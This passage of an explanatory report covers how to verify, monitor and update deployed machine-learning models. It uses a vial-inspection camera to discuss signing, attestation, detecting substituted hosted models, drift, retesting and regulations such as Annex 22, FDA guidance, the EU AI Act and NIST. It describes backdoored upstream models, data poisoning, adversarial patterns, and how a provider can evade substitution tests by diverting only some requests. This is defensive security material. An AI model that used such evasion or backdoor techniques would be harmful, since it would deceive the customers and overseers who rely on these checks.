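The company should hash every file that affects the output, including the image filter and the acceptance threshold. The model itself may consist of several files. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* gives the example of a brain-tumour model with one file for the network's structure and another for its parameters. (C2PA is a coalition best known for a standard that records where photographs and videos come from.) If the company hashed only the parameters, the hash would stay the same when someone changed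 the structure. The company should not copy the guidance's use of SHA-1 in one example, because researchers can make two different files with the same hash under that older function.

An intruder who can replace a file in the registry may also be able to replace its hash in the list of hashes. The publisher can make this detectable by signing the list, called a manifest, with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make a valid one. If the intruder changes a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if they change the manifest, the signature check fails.

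A valid signature doesn't prove that the correct model is installed. Version 3.1 has a valid signature too, so the inspection computer has to check that the manifest is for version 3.2. It also has to check that the signature comes from the expected signer. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires users to specify the signer's identity, since otherwise they would learn only that somebody had signed the model. Someone who steals the company's private key can produce a valid signature for any model.

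Signing models is becoming easier. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs and verifies models of any format and size. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the common specification that followed in June 2025. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, has published a paper on signing that defines maturity levels and uses NVIDIA as a case study.

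NVIDIA's example shows that a large publisher can sign everything it releases. It is weak evidence that signing is common, because NVIDIA helped develop the software and the specification. C2PA gives no figures for how many models carry its credentials. The number of signed models would also be a poor measure of how many users check the signatures.

### When to check

NVIDIA's serving software automatically checks downloaded files against their checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure that users carry out themselves. A company that relies on the automatic check would catch a damaged download but might miss a model that had been replaced along with its checksum.

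If the vial company checks the signature only when it downloads version 3.2, it will miss any later edit to the file, which the line loads from disk every morning. Checking at every load would catch such an edit, but not a bit flip in memory, which leaves the file on disk and its hash unchanged.

To find a change in memory, the company has to check the copy in memory or watch how the model behaves. For example, it could test the model every hour on ten photographs of vials, some sound and some cracked. If a bit flip has reduced the model to guessing, it has a one in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. If the model fails the test, reloading the file would restore the correct weights, unless the memory is still under attack.

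Such a test is unlikely to find a backdoor, because a backdoor responds only to the attacker's pattern. A hash check is better for this. C2PA describes attacks that hide a harmful function in unimportant layers, or add new layers, with hardly any effect on accuracy. The company's 10,000-photograph test might not detect such a change, but if the change came after signing, the hash would no longer match.

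### When the signed model is already bad

Google explains that signatures let users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. They don't show that the model is good. Suppose the upstream image model has a backdoor that makes it treat a small blue dot as a sign that the glass is sound. The vial company trains the model further, gets 99.6% on its usual test and signs the result. Every later signature check will succeed, even though the backdoor may still work.

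Credentials for training data have the same limit. A hash can show that nobody has changed a dataset since its owner hashed it. If the glass supplier contributed mislabelled photographs before that, the hash covers them too. C2PA goes too far when it claims that a model trained with protected data and software "can then be used to make secure predictions", because a record of where data came from doesn't show that the data is good.

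A C2PA manifest is still useful after somebody discovers a problem, because it can list a model's ingredients, such as the base model and the data used for further training. If the upstream firm later reports a backdoor, the vial company can look up which of its models came from the affected version and withdraw them.

Adapters complicate these records. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customises a base model and can't work without it. A company that verifies the base model but not the adapter doesn't know what it is running. C2PA allows an adapter to be recorded either as a fine-tuned model or as one of two models that work together, but it has no general guidance yet for systems that combine several models.

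### Remote attestation

A customer can't check files on a provider's server as it can on its own computer, but remote attestation lets the server's hardware report what is running. As the server starts, the hardware hashes the software being loaded, then signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. To cover the model too, the approved software has to either hash the weights and include the result in the report or refuse to load any weights except the approved ones.

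This normally takes place inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the server's operator can't read or alter. NVIDIA offers one on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the slowdown on an H100, a Hopper GPU, with a small language model. With one request at a time, the protected server produced 15% less text per second. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial provider works, it produced about 3% less, though the first token took 79 milliseconds to arrive instead of 68.

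Attestation moves the customer's trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer, but it also needs the provider's help because the customer has to know which hashes to expect. Cai and colleagues argue that this requires open-source serving software and some way to publish or verify the model's hash. They see adoption by providers as the main obstacle.

Attestation doesn't show that the approved software has no bugs or that the approved model is sound. It may also miss changes made after the hardware takes its measurements. The original attack on the A6000 would fail under NVIDIA's confidential computing regardless of attestation, because a whole GPU is given to one customer, so an attacker can't share its memory.

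### Immutable records

FICO, the American credit-scoring company, keeps an immutable blockchain ledger of how it develops its models, though the models themselves can still be altered. The ledger also contains rules for monitoring each model in use, according to FICO's *More Than an Audit Trail*. For example, developers might expect two of a model's internal features to be active together 1% of the time and set the acceptable range at 0.5% to 1.2%. If the rate leaves that range, the monitoring software alerts a person.

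The ledger makes it harder to widen the range after an alert and claim it was always that wide. But FICO expects staff to respond to alerts by adjusting how they use the scores, disabling a feature or switching to a simpler backup model, all of which change the system.

The monitoring might detect tampering indirectly. A bit flip that multiplied a weight by 65,536 would probably push several features out of range, but a backdoor used once a month probably wouldn't. FICO is describing its own product and gives no figures for how often the alerts identify real problems.

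### Detecting a substituted model from its answers

Many customers can only send a hosted model requests and read its answers. The provider could save money by running a smaller model under the same name, or a compressed copy with its weights rounded to fewer digits. (Providers also change models openly or by mistake, and the customer may see the same symptoms.)

The customer has to compare distributions of answers rather than look for exact matches, because even servers running the advertised model give different answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several services at temperature zero, and no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model.

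Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of data come from the same source. In their main experiments, they took 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. They collected an average of ten answers per passage from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service, or 250 from each. They then calculated

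$$D = \overline{k}(P,P) + \overline{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\overline{k}(P,Q),$$

where $P$ is the trusted set, $Q$ is the service's set, and $\overline{k}$ is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same passage have the same token.

Suppose two trusted answers agree at 20 positions on average, two of the service's answers agree at 22, and a trusted answer and a service answer agree at 15. Then $D = 20 + 22 - 30 = 12$. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and $D$ would be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a $D$ of 12, the customer mixes all 500 answers, splits them at random into two new sets and calculates $D$ again. If eight of 1,000 such shuffles give 12 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and the customer can conclude that the service's answers come from a different distribution.

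A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. With 250 answers from each side and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4% across several degrees of rounding and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). The test was much weaker against the mildest rounding, from 32 bits to 16. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between unrelated models but only about three quarters of swaps between similar Llama models.

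A customer could catch more changes by repeating the test. At 77.4% power, three independent tests would all miss a change only about 1% of the time. But the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to 14%, and repeating the test would help much less with changes it can barely detect.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models from one of nine providers. They compared each service with the weights that Meta had published, at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, so that ordinary 16-bit rounding wouldn't count against a provider. Eleven of the 31 differed. Chance can't explain that, because with a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one honest service in 31 should fail. All four of Perplexity's services failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Each test cost less than a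 dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

These results don't show that the 11 services were dishonest. A provider might have compressed the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its settings, and the test can't distinguish between these causes. Cai and colleagues warn that ordinary differences in serving software can also make an honest provider fail. A difference also doesn't always mean worse answers. On programming tasks, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy ($R^2 = 0.39$).

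They also found the test less powerful than the median figure suggests. On smaller models, it usually detected compression only slightly more often than its 5% false-alarm rate, although they used the same kind of prompts and the same answer length. It isn't clear why the results disagree, so a customer should first try the test on a model that the customer has compressed.

A provider can also hide a substitution by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If it diverts a share $s$ of them, then on average

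$$D_{\text{mixed}} = s^2 D .$$

If the provider diverts only 20% of requests, the 12 in the example falls to 0.48, and the customer would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, the test's detection rate was no better than its false-alarm rate when the provider diverted 20% of requests to a compressed model.

Other detection methods also have weaknesses. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's, but they were right only 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Asking a model what it is reveals its family at best, and a hidden instruction can make it give another name. Compression also hardly changes benchmark scores. It lowered one 70-billion-parameter model's score on a general knowledge test from 78.2% to 77.8%. A provider that recognises a well-known benchmark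 can also send those questions to the genuine model, so prompts from a customer's own work make a better test.

The most sensitive method requires the customer to have its own copy of the weights, and compares the probabilities that this copy and the deployed model assign to each token. This can reveal even slight compression, but the probabilities also vary a little with software and hardware, and many providers return few or none of them.

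A customer using a closed model such as GPT-5 has no weights to compare, but can compare its answers with those from the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for eight combinations of provider and model from "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one provider, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed significantly from the official ones on two benchmarks, and a separate fingerprinting method also pointed to a mismatch. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't prove a service is genuine, because the test covers only the answers sampled. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses mixed substitution, where a reseller diverts some requests to another model. Its method tries to estimate the share of requests diverted, and its main experiments cover 16 models from ten families.

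## When should a fixed model be changed, and what must be tested again?

A company that has stopped intruders and suppliers from altering its model must still decide when to make its own changes. Every change makes some test evidence obsolete, but a model that is never changed can become less accurate and easier to attack.

### What it costs to leave a model alone

Drift can make a static model less accurate in two ways. The photographs can change while the correct answers stay the same, as when the lamp above the vial line yellows. The correct answers can also change without any change in the photographs, as when the company starts to reject vials with small scratches. Checking only the photographs would reveal the yellowed lamp but not the new rule on scratches.

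In one measured example, the accuracy of Instacart's model fell from 93% to 61%, but that drop was unusually sudden. A yellowing lamp would reduce accuracy more slowly, and people might not notice for months.

A shift in the mix of inputs can also do harm, even if the model handles each kind as well as before. Suppose the model misses 2% of cracked vials, and the share of vials with cracks rises from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. Three times as many cracked vials will then pass inspection.

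The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a related failure in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client used an AI tool to rate how serious each departure from approved manufacturing procedure was. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the client also used it at a packaging site. Cases there lacked words the tool relied on, such as "sterile", and it rated them all low or medium, including some that were high risk. Staff approved each rating because it looked plausible, and they saw the error only when they compared several months of ratings by site. Bhandari gives no figures, and the inputs changed because the client used the tool at a new site, not because time had passed. But the case is still a good reason not to rely on reviewers who see one output at a time to notice drift.

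The vial company could have inspectors check 1,000 of the model's decisions each week. At 99.6% accuracy they would find about four errors, and at 99.0% about ten. If the company investigates whenever the inspectors find ten or more errors in a week, it will have a false alarm less than once every two years, and it will notice a fall to 99.0% within three weeks about 90% of the time.

A frozen model also stays vulnerable to any attack that works on it. In the earlier risk estimate, the glass supplier's pattern had a 10% chance of fooling the camera. Once the supplier has a pattern that works, the chance is close to 100% for the next delivery. By the same estimate, each successful attack sends 100 cracked vials to patients, so six monthly deliveries would send 600.

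The same pattern may work at every plant that runs a copy of the model. Suppose 20 plants each need a model, and each model has a 5% chance of having a weakness that the supplier can find. If the plants use 20 independently made models, there is a 64% chance that at least one plant is vulnerable, but almost no chance that all of them are. If they share one model, the chance that any plant is vulnerable falls to 5%, but if one is, all 20 are. The average number of vulnerable plants is one in both cases, so the choice depends on how much worse it is for them all to fail together. Real models trained on similar data would share some weaknesses, so separate models would help less than this example suggests. A shared model is also easier to repair, because one fix works for every plant.

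That advantage is much smaller if the developer has published the weights. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded, and the old file's signature will still verify. Users who miss the announcement will keep running the flawed version. Attackers keep white-box access to it and can use it as a substitute model when they attack the new one. If the developer made the new version by lightly fine-tuning the old one, many attacks developed on the old version will probably transfer.

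### How often to update

If drift is steady, the company can estimate how often to update. Let $K$ be the cost of retraining and retesting, and suppose that drift adds $a$ to the monthly cost of errors every month. If the company updates every $T$ months and each update undoes the drift, the average monthly cost is

$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{aT}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{a}} .$$

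With $K$ = £20,000 and $a$ = £400, the best interval is ten months. If automated tests cut $K$ to £5,000, the best interval falls to five months. Cheaper retesting is therefore worth more than the money it saves directly, because it also lets the company correct drift sooner.

The formula doesn't help with a sudden change like the one at Instacart, or with a newly discovered attack. It also assumes that updates do no harm, which the company can't know until it tests them.

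### What regulators allow

Draft Annex 22, which the European Commission and PIC/S released for comment in July 2025, limits critical uses to static models with deterministic outputs. A company may change these models only under change control, and PIC/S wants it to justify fully any decision not to retest after a change. Change control covers the model, the system and process around it, and the physical objects that the model uses as input. A new type of glass would therefore count as a change even if the software stayed the same.

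The company should also monitor the model's performance regularly, define metrics for drift in the inputs, and have effective measures to detect unauthorised changes. PIC/S gives deteriorating lighting as an example of what monitoring should catch. The draft is strict about learning in use, but it does not require a regulator to approve each new version.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering the ban on adaptive and probabilistic models in critical uses. The draft annex received about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, which announces this summer's expert workshop, lists questions for the experts, including how the annex could accommodate such models, how companies should validate models that adapt, and how guardrails (checks around a model that block or flag bad outputs) can stay effective when the model changes. EMA also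 asked whether the annex needs its own wording on tampering, how a manufacturer can track changes made by a cloud supplier, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

EMA may still keep the ban, since asking experts about it doesn't commit the agency to a change. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules delivery of the final text to the European Commission for the fourth quarter of 2026, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting list publication for early 2027. Until then, manufacturers have only the 2025 draft to plan with.

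The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to market the device. Under the current edition (2025), the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

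Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in adults' X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model once a year on images from more hospitals, test each version on 2,000 held-out images, and release it only if it finds at least as many fractures as before. A version that passed could go straight to hospitals. A version for children's X-rays probably couldn't, because Healthcare Dive reports that changes have to stay within the device's intended use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the FDA's guidance explains when a change still needs a new application.

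The FDA's recommendations aren't binding, so a manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law. They also don't seem to have led quickly to devices that learn in use. According to Healthcare Dive, FDA official Jessica Paulsen told an advisory committee in November (apparently 2024) that the agency had authorised plans for several types of application but no adaptive AI device.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system "and its performance"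 that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

An unplanned change isn't automatically a substantial one. But the Act requires robustness, and a provider can hardly know whether an update has affected robustness without testing it. The exemption covers pre-determined changes in performance, so a statement that the model will learn from new data doesn't seem to be enough. A provider would be wise to also state how far performance may change before the provider stops or reverses the learning.

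The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes offline learning, which ends before approval, from online learning, which continues in operation. The second issue of its machine learning concept paper, from March 2024, covers offline learning and models frozen at approval. EASA describes the paper as a basis for later rules and not yet definitive guidance.

In November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled ones), in systems that assist people or work alongside them. A second proposal is meant to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*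 (2025) said it would follow in 2026.

EASA (2026), in a summary for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists configuration control among the evidence it expects and suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect drift and declining performance. The summary sets out no route for approving a model that learns in flight. In June 2026 EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Engineers can train a model this way in a simulator and then freeze it, so the addition doesn't necessarily mean learning in flight.

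| Rules | Can the model learn in use? | How a new version gets into use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Not in critical uses | The company assesses the change and retests or justifies not doing so | Draft, under reconsideration |
| FDA change plans | None authorised by about late 2024 | Without a new application, if the plan covers it | Non-binding guidance |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within limits set in advance | New assessment if the modification is substantial | Law, with duties that apply in phases |
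| EASA | Outside the scope of the 2024 concept paper | Under configuration control, with evidence for the change | Concept papers and a proposal |

Advance plans work best for changes a manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining on images from new hospitals. They work less well for attacks, because a manufacturer can't describe the repair for a weakness nobody has found, though it could at least describe the tests any repair has to pass.

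### Version pinning and its limit

A company that rents a model can pin a version only if the supplier lets the company's software request that version by name. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) develops shared software and standards for finance. Its *AI Model Version Pinning* advises banks, before signing a contract, to ask for the right to choose a version, release notes, advance notice of retirements, access to new versions for testing, and a reasonable period in which to move. It also says the supplier should not force an update on software in use.

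FINOS wants the bank itself to test each new version before the switch, keep a rehearsed plan for switching back, and log which version produced each output. The bank should also monitor the pinned version, because the inputs can drift and researchers can discover new weaknesses in it. FINOS sees pinning as a way to control upgrades rather than avoid them indefinitely.

Pinning ends when the supplier retires the version. Anthropic, for example, announced on 30 June 2025 that it would retire Claude Opus 3 from its developer service on 5 January 2026. Software pinned to a retired version stops working unless its operator has moved it to another one. A customer whose retest takes four months could manage with six months' notice but not with two. FINOS doesn't define a "reasonable" notice period, so the customer should work out how long its retest takes before negotiating one.

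If the supplier retires the old version in January and the new one turns out to be worse in March, the customer can't go back. The customer also can't run new tests on the old version after it is retired, so it should save that version's answers to its test inputs beforehand, because the comparison in the next example requires them.

A company that downloads open weights avoids forced retirement of the model, but it has to find and repair the model's weaknesses itself or wait for the developer to publish a fix.

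### A retest worked through

Suppose the vial company has retrained version 3.2 and wants to know whether the new version, 3.3, is better. Because 3.2 rarely errs on ordinary vials, the company collects 2,000 difficult photographs and runs both versions on all of them. Version 3.2 gets 120 wrong. Version 3.3 corrects 40 of those errors but makes 30 new ones, so it gets 110 wrong. Accuracy rises from 94.0% to 94.5%, but 1.5% of the photographs go from right to wrong.

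The standard error of the change is $\sqrt{70}/2000$, or 0.42 points, by the formula for paired comparisons given earlier. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.3. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would happen about 28% of the time, so the improvement may be luck. The new errors are better established, since the 95% interval for their share is roughly 1.0% to 2.1%.

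The company should next look at which errors changed:

| Type of error | Corrected | New | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound vial rejected | 38 | 18 | 20 fewer |
| Cracked vial accepted | 2 | 12 | 10 more |
| All errors | 40 | 30 | 10 fewer |

Version 3.3 wastes less medicine but accepts more cracked vials. It is the worse version if accepting a cracked vial does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a sound one, and for an injected medicine it does far more than that. The increase in accepted cracked vials is also hard to explain by chance. If neither version were better with cracked vials, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1% of the time. This increase is the only change the company can be fairly sure of, and the overall accuracy doesn't show it.

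Under the PIC/S draft, the company could set a separate pass mark before the test for each subgroup of inputs, such as each type and severity of defect. A rule that version 3.3 must not accept more cracked vials than version 3.2 would have settled the matter without an argument about averages. PIC/S also wants a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but the draft doesn't specify whether an older version of the model counts as one.

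The company could instead run both versions and reject a vial if either version rejects it. Compared with 3.2 alone, that would catch two more cracked vials among the 2,000 and waste 18 more sound ones. Running both might be worth the money, but the company would then have two models to secure and retest.

The company also has to keep track of how often it tests on the same photographs. Suppose the engineers train five candidates that are all as accurate as 3.2, test each on the 2,000 photographs and keep the one that scores highest. If the five results vary independently, its score will be, on average, about half a point above its true accuracy, which is as large as the gain in the example. This may be why PIC/S wants companies to record which data they have used for testing, when, and how many times. Testing the final candidate on new photographs avoids the problem.

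### Which robustness evidence to renew

None of this measures resistance to attack. How much of the robustness evidence the company has to renew depends on what has changed.

| What changed | Ordinary test | Attack tests | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, by retraining or fine-tuning | Repeat | Design and run new attacks | Recompute |
| Numerical precision | Repeat | Design and run new attacks | Recompute, unless the proof allows for the new rounding |
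| Image filter | Repeat | Attack through the new filter | Valid at the network's input, but work out again what they cover at the camera |
| Acceptance threshold | Recount from saved scores | Attack the new threshold | Prove the new condition |
| Camera or type of glass | Repeat on new photographs | Repeat on new photographs | Compute for new photographs |
| Nothing, but researchers publish a new attack | No need | Run the new attack | Still valid within their budget |

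After a model's weights change, testers should first replay the adversarial examples that fooled the old version. This is quick and shows whether the known weakness has gone, but those examples exploit the old weights, so replaying them can miss weaknesses in the new ones. Version 3.3 might reject 98% of the patterned vials that fooled 3.2 and still have a robust accuracy of only 60% against new patterns designed for it. Testers should also keep some of the known examples out of training, or the replay may only show that 3.3 has memorised them.

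The testers may have better attacks than they had for the previous version, 3.2. If robust accuracy falls from 90% to 80% after the update, they should run the new attacks on 3.2 as well. If 3.2 also drops to 80%, the earlier test was too weak and the update did not cause the drop.

For certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, engineers recompute the constant only once for the new weights, but they have to repeat randomised smoothing or complete verification for every test photograph. Complete verification can take weeks for a large set, so the company may not have the results when it needs to decide.

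### Releasing an urgent fix

Suppose staff discover that the supplier's pattern works, and a full retest of any new version would take six weeks. The company should first look for protection that doesn't require changing the model, such as refusing the supplier's deliveries, inspecting the vials by hand or stopping the line. If it can do one of these for six weeks at an acceptable cost, it doesn't need to release a poorly tested model.

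If the company can't, perhaps because patients would run out of the medicine, it can release a patched version on limited evidence. Suppose it tests the patch on 300 cracked vials without the pattern, all of which version 3.2 rejects, and 60 cracked vials with the pattern, and the patch rejects all 360. The company can then be 95% confident that the patch misses no more than about 1% of the ordinary cracked vials that 3.2 would have caught, and no more than about 5% of the patterned ones.

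These bounds are loose, but even at the pessimistic end of both, the patch is much safer than keeping version 3.2. If 1,000 ordinary cracked vials arrive in a year, the patch lets at most ten more past the camera, and after the leak test an average of half a vial reaches a patient. If 2,000 patterned vials arrive, the patch lets up to 100 past the camera and five reach patients, compared with 100 reaching patients under version 3.2. The company should also test the patched model on a few hundred sound vials, because a model that rejects everything would pass both tests.

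The limited test doesn't show what happens if the supplier changes the pattern. Finding out requires a new attack test against the patched weights, and the supplier may try a new pattern before the company runs that test. The patch should therefore have an expiry date, by which the company either finishes the full retest or returns to inspecting by hand. Until then, staff should check more of the model's decisions than usual.

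FINOS advises companies to release new versions in stages and be ready to switch back, but both steps carry risks when the new version fixes a security weakness. Patching one line first limits the damage if the patch is bad, but it leaves the other lines open to the attack. Switching back to 3.2 would restore the weakness, so the company should fall back on manual inspection.

The company also has to fit the release into its change control. Draft Annex 22 has no separate procedure for emergencies, but its rule on justified decisions could cover a short test now and a full one later. The company should record which tests it postponed, who accepted the risk and when the patch expires.

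## What do AI risk frameworks say about the two risks?

Draft Annex 22 and the FDA's change plans each apply to one industry. General AI risk frameworks have to fit everything from spam filters to military drones, so they give much less detail on how to test a model or when to retest it. Most are also voluntary. The main exception is the EU AI Act, whose robustness requirements don't apply yet.

### What NIST asks for

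NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central part of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions. An organisation sets its policies and responsibilities (govern), works out what a system is for and what could go wrong (map), tests and monitors the system (measure), and acts on the results (manage). NIST lists outcomes for the organisation to achieve under each function.

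Three of these outcomes matter most for perturbation and model changes. Under Measure 2.4, the organisation monitors how the system and its components behave in production. Under Measure 2.7, it evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. Under Manage 4.1, it carries out a monitoring plan that includes incident response, recovery and change management.

The wording allows very weak evidence. The vial company could add random noise to 100 photographs, find no new errors, and file the result as its security evaluation. It would have evaluated and documented something, but random noise reveals almost nothing about a deliberate attack. The core text doesn't mention adversarial examples or specify a perturbation budget, attack or pass mark. Measure 2.7 also covers security only "as identified in the map function", so a company that never thought of a dishonest supplier would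 have no reason to test for one.

A good auditor could still reject that evaluation, but only if they already knew how attacks work. Measure 2.3 calls for evidence from conditions similar to those in which the system is used, Measure 2.13 calls for a check on whether the tests are effective, and Measure 1.1 calls for a record of any risk that the organisation can't or won't measure.

NIST gives more detail in a companion Playbook of suggested actions, and says organisations may use as many or as few of them as they like. The Playbook's entry on security, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7* reproduces, does list adversarial examples as a common concern. The entry also suggests red-teaming, partly to find mismatches between a system's claimed and actual performance, and using metrics such as time-to-bypass, the time attackers need to get past a system.

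NIST's *Manage*, another part of the Playbook, suggests red-teaming at set intervals, keeping a version history, and keeping a database that records each change to the system, the reason for it, and how it was made, tested and deployed. It advises buyers of other companies' AI to treat incomplete change management as a warning sign. It also suggests that organisations document how the people in charge will handle changes in accuracy, whether from perturbation ("an adversary's attempts to disrupt the AI") or from drift (unrelated changes in the system's surroundings).

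If the vial company followed all of these suggestions, it would have most of the records it needs. It could still miss tampering, because a version history contains only the changes people record. Finding unrecorded changes takes a technical check, such as comparing hashes.

Monitoring is also harder than the short wording of Measure 2.4 implies. Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on monitoring AI after deployment, say that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still at an early stage. The vial company can monitor its model fairly easily, because inspectors can look at a vial and tell whether the model was right. A company with a chatbot may have no agreed correct answer to compare the chatbot's output with.

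NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. A company that cites "Measure 2.7" in its procedures should therefore say which edition it means.

### Other American texts

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, gives each type of attack a code. Evasion, the attack that uses adversarial examples, is NISTAML.022, and its black-box form is NISTAML.025. The codes make it easier to see whether a supplier tested for the attack a customer is worried about. The taxonomy is voluntary too, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. This is reasonable, since an attack that works 10% of the time may be tolerable in an app that sorts holiday photographs but not in a factory that fills vials. However, without a recommended limit, the company decides what counts as a pass.

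NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. In each area, it proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for every outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework. Companies can use these priorities to decide what to work on first, but not to judge when the work is good enough. Collins (2025), in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*, reported that NIST planned an initial public draft for 2026, which would not be the final version.

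The profile won't be binding either, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to use it as a benchmark for reasonable care.

DoD (2025), the US Defense Department's guide to tailoring cybersecurity controls for AI, describes its content as guidance and best practice, and lets each part of the department choose how to apply it. The existing requirement to assess and authorise every system before use still applies. A system's owner may depart from the usual controls, but must record this in the security plan so that the official who authorises the system can consider it. If the departure leaves a risk untreated, the owner must track the risk until it is closed.

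The guide covers systems that contractors run for the department. It doesn't apply retroactively, but DoD wants owners of systems already in operation to use it when they update a system, where feasible, and in annual reviews of controls. Its list of threats relies heavily on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the research organisation MITRE. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* takes a similar approach for a wider audience, linking threats such as adversarial inputs and poisoning to security controls based on NIST standards. Neither document gives a figure for robustness, and the DoD guide leaves performance targets to other documents.

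NIST's most recent work, report IR 8621, summarises a workshop on incident management held on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Participants noted that an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also wanted detailed records of deployed models, data sources and suppliers' components. An investigator would need these records to work out which model version accepted vial 4,117.

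The report sets out plans but no requirements. NIST intends to update its incident response guide, SP 800-61, and to examine how its logging guide should cover events in a model's lifecycle and records of its origin (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

The "SI" in the report's title stands for "super intelligence". A recent executive order told federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In these documents the term covers any AI, including a camera that can only accept or reject vials, although elsewhere it usually means a system far more capable than any person. Anyone looking for American guidance now has to search for both terms.

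### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. Under Article 15(5), the system must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err (adversarial examples or model evasion) and poisoning of the training data or pre-trained components.

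The Act comes closer than the NIST texts to requiring a pass mark. Article 9(8) requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The provider chooses the thresholds, which only have to suit the system's purpose. A provider could therefore test against a weak attack with a small perturbation budget, and an assessor would have to argue that these choices were inappropriate. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage the development of robustness benchmarks and measurement methods, so the legislators evidently knew that accepted ones were lacking.

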